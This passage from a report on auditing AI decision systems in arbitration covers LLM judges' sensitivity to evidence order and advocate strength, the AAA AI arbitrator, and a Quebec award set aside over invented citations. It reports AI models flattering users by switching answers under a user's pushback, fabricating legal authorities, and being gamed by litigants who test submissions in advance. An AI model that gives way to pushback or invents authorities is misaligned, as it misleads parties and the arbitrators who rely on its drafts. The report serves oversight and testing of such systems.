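The interim rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings regardless of which passage came last. A court could easily produce the same effect by having software assess the prosecution's evidence before it receives the defence's.

Bessis and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of order by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the difference by 0.32 points, but the same instruction had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2. Telling the models to be ready to justify their ratings had no reliable effect on GPT-4o but increased the difference for GPT-5.2 by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. A court that used either instruction would therefore need to test it again with each new model version.

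### Stronger and weaker advocates

Reyes might hire an excellent lawyer while Hill writes her own defence. A good judge listens to both and can change her mind, but she should not simply side with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the choice of advocate affected the decisions of 20 model configurations acting as judges. Most of the configurations came in pairs that differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

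The cases were 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Each judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. Since a computer assigned the advocates to sides at random, each would win about half the time if the judge model ignored the quality of the advocacy. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half:

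persuadability = |wins by one advocate − wins by the other| / (2 × number of trials)

GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, the better advocate in the most one-sided pairing won 73 per cent of the time, a persuadability of 0.23. Across all 20 configurations, persuadability in the most one-sided pairing ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which corresponds to win rates of 63 to 91 per cent.

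A win rate sets a minimum on how many decisions would change if the parties exchanged advocates, though it does not give the exact number. Suppose that in 46 of 100 cases the better advocate would win for either side, and in the other 54 the same party would win whoever argued. The better advocate wins all of the 46 and half of the 54, or 73. A win rate of 73 per cent therefore means that exchanging advocates would change the winning party in at least 46 per cent of cases. The minimum is always twice the persuadability, so for these configurations it runs from 26 to 81 per cent. Each pairing had only about 100 trials per judge model, so these figures have a margin of error of up to 19 points.

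In another test, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and counted how often the winner changed. It changed in 11 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 per cent for GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting. They attribute most of these changes to the order, but that may not be right for every model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smaller reasoning budget and no arguments to read, it gave its usual answer 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same case would differ 11 to 20 per cent of the time, so the 11 per cent seen after reversal could be ordinary variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, the same calculation gives 3 to 6 per cent, while reversing the order changed 18 per cent of results. An auditor should rerun the identical file, including the arguments, to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation.

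Neither model size nor the amount of reasoning had a simple effect on persuadability. Large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were mostly less persuadable than small ones from the same company. More reasoning made these large models slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons but often made smaller models more persuadable, and nearly all these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest average persuadability, apparently because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. When it saw only an argument against its original answer, it switched 82 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 19 per cent for the three companies' large models. An auditor who measured only persuadability could have mistaken its nearly random decisions for independent judgment.

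Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched more often when an argument against its original answer came as a user's reply to that answer (55 to 66 per cent of cases) than when it came with the facts (11 to 18 per cent). Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. A court would create the same conditions if it sent out a draft award and let only the losing party respond.

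The study did not compare the models with judges deciding the same cases, so it shows that the models are unstable but not that judges would be more stable. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues' finding on legal representation suggests that advocates affect human decisions too. In eight trials, an advocate model that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments faced the same model without the summary. The informed version won more often in every trial, though usually by a small margin, so some of the persuasion came from better legal content, which ought to influence a judge.

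Two law graduates provided the closest thing to a human benchmark by judging which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but neither rated GPT-4o the worst, whereas the judge models did. An auditor could measure how advocacy affects human judges by randomly giving some a file with strong advocacy for the builder and others the same file with weak advocacy, then compare the effect with that on the software.

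### The same contract put to different models

Suppose that, before Reyes starts on the roof, another customer offers him so much for the same week that he could fully compensate Hill for breaking their contract and still earn more. Some legal scholars think he may break it, because a contract gives him a choice between performing and paying. Others think breaking the promise would be wrong even if he pays.

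*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, by Rizner, describes an experiment that he and Matthew Krzus published in 2025. They collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. All five models correctly calculated that a breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic does not explain the difference. Instructing the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0.

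The models were giving advice rather than deciding a dispute, and a model that tells Reyes to keep his promise might still award Hill only ordinary compensation if he breaks it. But the same sentence moved two models' answers in opposite directions, so a court that changes supplier and keeps its old instructions could get different decisions.

Models can also agree with one another more than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models and three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. On points the marking rules did not cover, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, while 22 of the models came close to the majority's marks. An auditor who asks several models for a second opinion may therefore never learn that another coherent reading exists.

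OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in these experiments. The percentages may not hold for the newer models, but the variation between versions is a reason to test each new one.

### Litigants who learn the system's habits

An agreement rate can become obsolete even if nobody changes the software, because litigants change what they put in the file. Suppose the software treats any friendly email from a customer as written consent to extra work. In the test files, 10 per cent of claims contain such an email. The software agrees with arbitrators on half of those claims and 94 per cent of the rest, so its overall agreement is about 90 per cent. Builders' lawyers then discover this and tell their clients to ask every customer for a short thank-you email. Once 40 per cent of claims contain one, agreement falls to 76 per cent.

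Lawyers have always studied judges' habits, but they usually can't be sure which judge will hear the case, and they can't test a draft on her. If the court uses a commercial model, a lawyer can try a hundred versions of a submission on it overnight and file the most successful one. Insurers and large builders would probably learn what works long before someone like Hill, who may go to arbitration once in her life.

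Suttle and Lillis found some patterns that litigants might exploit. When two advocates made different numbers of arguments, Gemini 3 Pro sided with the one who made more only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, while four Qwen configurations did so 55 to 59 per cent of the time. Across all the judge models, submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. These are correlations, and advocates may appeal to purpose when they have no better argument. Still, a lawyer with access to the model could easily test whether exploiting these patterns works.

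The auditor should test whether skilled advocates can exploit the system before litigants' lawyers do. She can give a few experienced advocates access to it and pay them to win weak cases without inventing facts. A panel of judges then decides the cases they won, because a submission that also persuades the judges may simply be a good one. The cases that the advocates won with the system but lost with the judges show which tactics litigants are likely to learn.

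### A re-test after every update

A new version of a model may be better on average and still decide many individual cases differently, so each update needs a new test. The smallest useful test needs a fixed set of case files, the old version's decisions on them, and a limit on how many outcomes may change, which the court sets before anyone sees the new results.

Most of the test files should be a random sample of the system's ordinary work, with some difficult ones added. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer an easy way to produce the difficult ones. They had a model summarise each split appeal and change the names, and they estimate that about 13,000 American decisions would suit the method. Their 500 questions are public, so an auditor would have to make new ones. She must keep the set secret from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the model to it. If the model runs on the vendor's computers,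 the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping or inspecting the test files.

She then compares the two versions file by file. In this invented example, a panel of judges has decided 500 yes-or-no claims:

| | New version matches panel | New version differs from panel |
|---|---|---|
| Old version matches panel | 395 | 30 |
| Old version differs from panel | 30 | 45 |

Both versions match the panel in 425 cases, or 85 per cent, but 60 claimants would get a different result from one version than from the other. Agreement rates alone would not show this. Using the same files for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. The margin of error on the difference in agreement is about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 4 if each version had decided a separate set of 500 files.

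Some decisions would have changed even without an update, so the auditor first runs the old version twice. Suppose 5 of the 500 results change. The court decides to accept a new version only if it changes fewer than 5 per cent of outcomes. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is below that limit, the auditor should pass the update only if it changes no more than 16 of the 500 results. This update fails because it changes 60.

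The court need not reject a failed update for good, because 30 of the changes brought the software into line with the panel. But judges should read the 60 files before the new version decides any real claims, starting with cases in which the panel was unanimous and the old version agreed with it. They should also check whether the changes mostly hurt one side. The auditor should repeat the tests of wording and evidence order on part of the set, since GPT-5.2 responded so differently from GPT-4o to the same instructions.

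All of this requires the old version's decisions, so the auditor should store them, including those from repeated runs, while that version is still available. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, and they had to repeat some of the original trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro to make a valid comparison. Rizner suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI should name a "model of record" in advance, but naming a version in a contract is of little use if its developer can withdraw it. A court should therefore negotiate a period in which both versions remain available, and keep enough judges to hear the cases if the new version fails.

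## Checking a system in use

Re-testing a system on stored files shows how an update changes it, but for most new disputes, only the person who signs the decision checks the system's work. The reliability of that check depends on what the person saw before signing.

### The roof dispute before an AI arbitrator

If both agreed, Reyes and Hill could take their dispute to the AI arbitrator that AAA-ICDR launched on 3 November 2025. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and the National Law Review, their case would go through roughly these steps:

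1. Reyes uploads his claim, his evidence and any legal authority he relies on. The software describes each item, and he corrects the descriptions. Hill then responds in the same way.
2. The software lists the people and companies involved, to reveal conflicts of interest. The Association assigns a human arbitrator, and either party can object to her.
3. The software summarises the claims, each side's position and the main issues, and adds a timeline. Both parties read this and comment.
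4. The arbitrator reads the summaries and comments and edits the software's account of the key issues. The software then analyses each issue, and she can give it feedback.
5. The software drafts an award. She revises it if necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Hill could correct a timeline that wrongly put her email before the work. But if the timeline is right and the analysis still treats her late email as written consent, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiency before issuing the award.

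The Association trained the software on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the National Law Review, and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. An auditor should keep those awards out of any test.

Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported in May that the American Arbitration Association would extend its AI arbitrator later that year to other types of dispute, which it had not yet specified. In June the Association's website still offered the AI arbitrator only for two-party, documents-only construction cases. The non-binding Resolution Simulator also covers commercial disputes (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

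The Association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster. It also lists "100% Human Judgment", which describes who issues the awards and is not a measurement. The two numbers an auditor would want most are how often arbitrators change the draft and how often an arbitrator who has not seen the draft reaches the same result, but the Association's public descriptions of the system give neither.

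### What a signature is worth

Even a published revision rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose that arbitrators keep the draft's outcome in 95 per cent of cases. Some of them would have reached that outcome anyway, and others would have decided differently but went along with the draft. If *a* is the share of cases in which the arbitrator would have agreed without seeing the draft, and *d* is the share of the remaining cases in which she accepts it anyway, then

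approval rate = *a* + *d*(1 − *a*)

Very different arbitrators can produce the same rate:

| Would have agreed without the draft (*a*) | Accepts the draft when she would have disagreed (*d*) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |

At least two things can lead an arbitrator to accept a draft she would not have written. One is anchoring, in which a first figure or suggestion influences her later judgment even when she means to think afresh. The other is deference, in which she knowingly goes along with the draft because she trusts the software or wants to save time.

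The bail experiment in Dane County allows a rough estimate of their combined effect. Seeing the score raised the judges' agreement with its recommendation from 70 to about 76 per cent. The score therefore changed their decision in about 6 of every 30 cases in which they would have disagreed with it, so *d* was about 20 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, *d* could have been between about 7 and 33 per cent.

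A draft award may well influence an arbitrator more than a bail score influences a judge. A judge who rejects a score chooses the other option, but an arbitrator who rejects a draft has to write her own award. She has also approved the issues and read the software's analysis of them before she sees the draft, and intermediate steps like these can affect people's judgment. In the experiment with Polish criminal cases, people who gave an interim rating were about twice as sensitive to the order of the evidence as those who gave only a final one. That result is a reason to test the arbitration procedure, but it doesn't measure the procedure's effect, because the participants were weighing evidence rather than reviewing drafts.

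An arbitrator who reviews a draft instead of writing one also loses a safeguard. Quebec's Court of Appeal has observed that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator who edits someone else's reasons may never discover such a mistake.

### An award with invented authorities

Justice Martin Sheehan relied on that observation in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider, Osman, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. Its agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

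The arbitrator cited a scholarly article and four decisions to show that such deadlines are valid. The article could not be traced, and none of the decisions existed. The reference numbers he gave for three court judgments led to unrelated cases. He cited no other authority for his own reasoning.

On 22 April 2026, Sheehan set the award aside. He found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. The health authority objected that nobody had offered expert evidence that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires only proof on a balance of probabilities.

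Sheehan could establish that the authorities were false and that the award's legal reasoning depended on them, but he could not tell from the award which tool the arbitrator had used, what he had asked it, or how much of the text it had written. Sheehan called delegation the inevitable conclusion. But the arbitrator might have made up his own mind after the half-day hearing and asked the software only for supporting cases, which could also have produced the false citations.

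The judge also concluded that the breach had probably had a significant impact on the outcome. This is open to doubt, because elsewhere in the judgment he cites a real Court of Appeal decision that enforced a 120-day notice requirement against a contractor. An arbitrator who found that decision could have relied on it to dismiss Osman's claim. An audit that compared only outcomes might therefore have passed this award.

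Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and he said that a minor use, or one on a less important issue, might not justify annulling an award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. An American challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, raised a similar complaint, but according to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* the court dismissed it on jurisdictional grounds without deciding the point.

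Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented cases. If the Quebec arbitrator had spent an hour replacing the false citations with real ones, Sheehan would have had no evidence of delegation, even if the software had decided everything. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose the clue that exposed this award.

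Parties can also agree to give software a larger role. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that they could let it decide the whole dispute, and that a court would then have little room to annul the award. People who choose the Association's AI arbitrator accept only a machine's draft, and the Association promises that a human will decide. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* reports that the Association's guidance also tells arbitrators not to delegate their reasoned judgment. An audit can test whether they follow it.

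### Automatic checks on every award

It is easiest to start with errors that software can find. The Social Security Administration's Insight tool, for example, runs about 30 checks on disability decisions. Glaze and colleagues explain that it extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, combines them with the agency's data about the claimant, and flags possible errors. If a decision cites a rule that depends on age, Insight can compare the rule with the claimant's date of birth.

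With Insight, a person drafts the decision and the machine checks it, the reverse of the Association's process. Insight does not recommend an outcome or a particular correction, so it is less likely to anchor the judge. Staff could still become careless about problems it does not flag.

The evidence that Insight improves decisions is encouraging but limited. The agency first offered it to some appeals staff in early 2017, for voluntary use, and most of those who answered a survey found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. Internal studies linked its use to better work and faster processing. However, Glaze and colleagues report that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy, and on how often reviewers send cases back, have been limited. Staff who volunteer to use a checking tool may already be more careful than those who don't. Giving Insight to a random half of the staff would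 have separated its effect from that difference.

A similar program could check every construction award before the arbitrator signs it, by looking up each cited case, recalculating each sum and confirming that the award answers every claim. It would have caught the false references in Quebec, and it could catch the misuse of Hill's late email by comparing dates. It would be harder to build than Insight because construction awards vary more than disability decisions, which follow a fixed sequence of findings from a template. It could not settle whether "do whatever the roof needs" waived the writing clause.

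Arbitrus is a private arbitration service that uses AI to decide disputes from start to finish. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, its makers, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), write that it "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now". This is a far larger claim, but they support it with much the same kind of evidence. They ran Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical cases and graded its opinions, finding no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources.

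None of these three results measures whether a human arbitrator would have reached the same outcome. A program that ruled for the claimant every time, in complete opinions with genuine citations, could score just as well. With only 100 opinions, the true hallucination rate could still be about 3 per cent. Two of the paper's three authors had a stake in the result, as chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind Arbitrus. The claim could still be true, but testing it would require arbitrators to decide the same cases without seeing the software's answers.

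### A second decision without the draft

An arbitration service or court that already uses such software can run this test on its live cases. Suppose that it handles 2,000 disputes a year and audits 10 per cent of them:

1. When the parties have filed their last document, a computer selects one case in ten at random. It does not tell the arbitrator who will sign the award, so she has no reason to take extra care.
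2. A second arbitrator receives the parties' original documents, without the software's summaries, analysis or draft. She decides the case and writes a page of reasons.
3. The auditor saves the software's first draft, the signed award and the second arbitrator's decision, and compares their outcomes.
4. Two lawyers independently record the legal ground and the main facts behind each decision, so that the auditor can compare reasons as well.
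5. A panel of three arbitrators receives every case in which the draft and the second arbitrator differ on the outcome or the ground, mixed with some in which they agree. The panel members decide each case from the file first. They then read both sets of reasons, edited to the same length and format, without knowing who or what produced them.
6. The auditor publishes the results, including the unfavourable ones.

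The second arbitrator should work from the original documents because a summary can already favor one side. If the software's summary left out the telephone call and neither party noticed, an arbitrator who relied on it would make the same mistake as the software, and the auditor would record agreement.

With 2,000 cases, the sample contains 200. In this invented result, every case has a yes-or-no outcome:

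| | Signed award kept the draft's outcome | Signed award changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second arbitrator agreed with the draft | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| They differed, and the panel sided with the draft | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They differed, and the panel sided with the second arbitrator | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

The signing arbitrators approved the draft's outcome in 96 per cent of cases, but arbitrators who had not seen the draft reached the same outcome in only 80 per cent. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the formula gives a *d* of 80 per cent, meaning that signing arbitrators who would have decided differently accepted the draft four times out of five.

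The panel rejected the draft's outcome in 30 cases, and the signing arbitrators had corrected only 8 of these. That leaves 22 signed awards, or 11 per cent, that the panel would have decided the other way. At that rate, the full year's 2,000 cases would include about 220 such awards, although with sampling error the number could be anywhere from about 130 to 310.

The panel also rejected 10 of the second arbitrators' decisions, so the fair comparison is between 22 and 10. If the signed awards and the second decisions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one audit in 20. The auditor would have reason for concern, but she should get another year's sample before concluding that arbitrators do worse with the software than without it.

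To measure how often arbitrators agree with one another, she can have a third arbitrator decide 50 of the 200 cases, also without seeing the draft. The software's 80 per cent looks low if the second and third arbitrators agree in 45 of them (90 per cent), but not if they agree in only 40. With 50 cases the margin of error is 8 to 11 points, so this comparison too becomes more precise as years of data accumulate.

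The auditor also compares the reasons in the 160 matching cases. Suppose that in 24 of them, the software and the second arbitrator relied on different legal grounds. The panel might accept both grounds in 15 of these and reject the software's in the other 9. Those 9 drafts reached an acceptable result, but the same reasoning could produce a wrong one in another case.

The auditor also gives the panel 16 cases in which the software and the second arbitrator fully agree, but these are too few to rule out shared mistakes. Even if the panel finds no errors in them, the software and the arbitrator could both be wrong in up to about 17 per cent of such cases.

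Once the auditor has the disagreements, she can sort them by cause. The Social Security Administration's appeals office did this with heat maps, coloured tables that showed which errors most often led each court to return cases. Staff found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and that many probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right answer. A similar table for construction awards might show that the software does well on late payment but badly on waiver. The service could then send waiver cases to a human arbitrator from the start.

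### Cost, confidentiality and control

Gandall and colleagues assume that an efficient arbitrator charges $500 an hour, and spends three hours on the exchange of evidence, five on the parties' briefs and ten on writing the award. On those figures, a documents-only case costs $9,000 in arbitrator's fees. A second arbitrator who writes only a page of reasons might need eight hours, and each panel member five:

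| Task | Hours | Cost at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second decisions in 200 cases | 1,600 | $800,000 |
| Third decisions in 50 cases | 400 | $200,000 |
| Three panel members reading 80 cases | 1,200 | $600,000 |
| Total | 3,200 | $1,600,000 |

Spread over 2,000 cases, this comes to $800 each, not counting the auditor or the lawyers who record the reasons. If the software saves 35 per cent of the $9,000, or $3,150, the audit takes about a quarter of the saving. That seems a reasonable price for learning whether the awards are sound.

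A smaller service would find it harder to measure agreement precisely, because precision depends on the number of cases sampled rather than the percentage. If a service handled 200 disputes a year, a 10 per cent sample would contain only 20 cases, and an agreement rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The service would have to audit a much larger share of its cases or combine several years of samples.

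A cheaper addition, which would cover every case, is to have the arbitrator read the file and record a provisional outcome, with two or three sentences of reasons, before the software shows her any analysis. The service can then count how often she changes her mind after seeing the draft, and in which direction. Such a record would also have helped Sheehan find out whether the Quebec arbitrator had formed a view of his own. But a busy arbitrator who knows a draft is coming may give the provisional outcome little thought, so these records can supplement the second decisions but not replace them.

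The service can also test its reviewers with closed cases. It puts one error, such as a misdated email or a misdescribed precedent, into each of 40 old drafts and asks arbitrators to review them as usual. If they catch 26, they miss about a third, and the service's final safeguard is weaker than it had assumed.

Confidentiality is a more awkward problem, because many parties choose arbitration to keep their disputes private, and the second arbitrator and the panel have to read the whole file. The simplest solution is to ask both parties for permission when they opt in to the AI process, and to send the case to an ordinary arbitrator if either refuses. If the service let parties use the software but decline the audit, the sample might leave out the most sensitive disputes. The auditor should bind everyone who reads a file to secrecy and publish only totals.

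Sheehan also stressed that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret and must not discuss an undecided case with outsiders. The auditor should therefore collect the drafts automatically and have no contact with the signing arbitrator until she has issued the award.

If the panel later finds that an award was wrong, the losing party may have no remedy, since a Quebec court cannot annul an award merely for an error of law. Correcting the award before the arbitrator signs it would help that party, but the audited cases would then receive better treatment than the other 1,800 and would no longer represent them. A fairer rule, which the parties could accept at the outset, would let either of them reopen an award that the panel unanimously rejects.

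The service can collect the data most easily, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. The American Arbitration Association has an AI Governance Committee that oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. Such a committee can find and fix problems, but outsiders cannot tell how it would handle an embarrassing agreement rate. A government audit office or judicial inspectorate could audit a public court's system. Private arbitration has no obvious equivalent, so the service would have to pay a university or a group of retired judges to do it. The contract should let the auditor draw the sample, choose the second arbitrators and publish the results without the service's approval.
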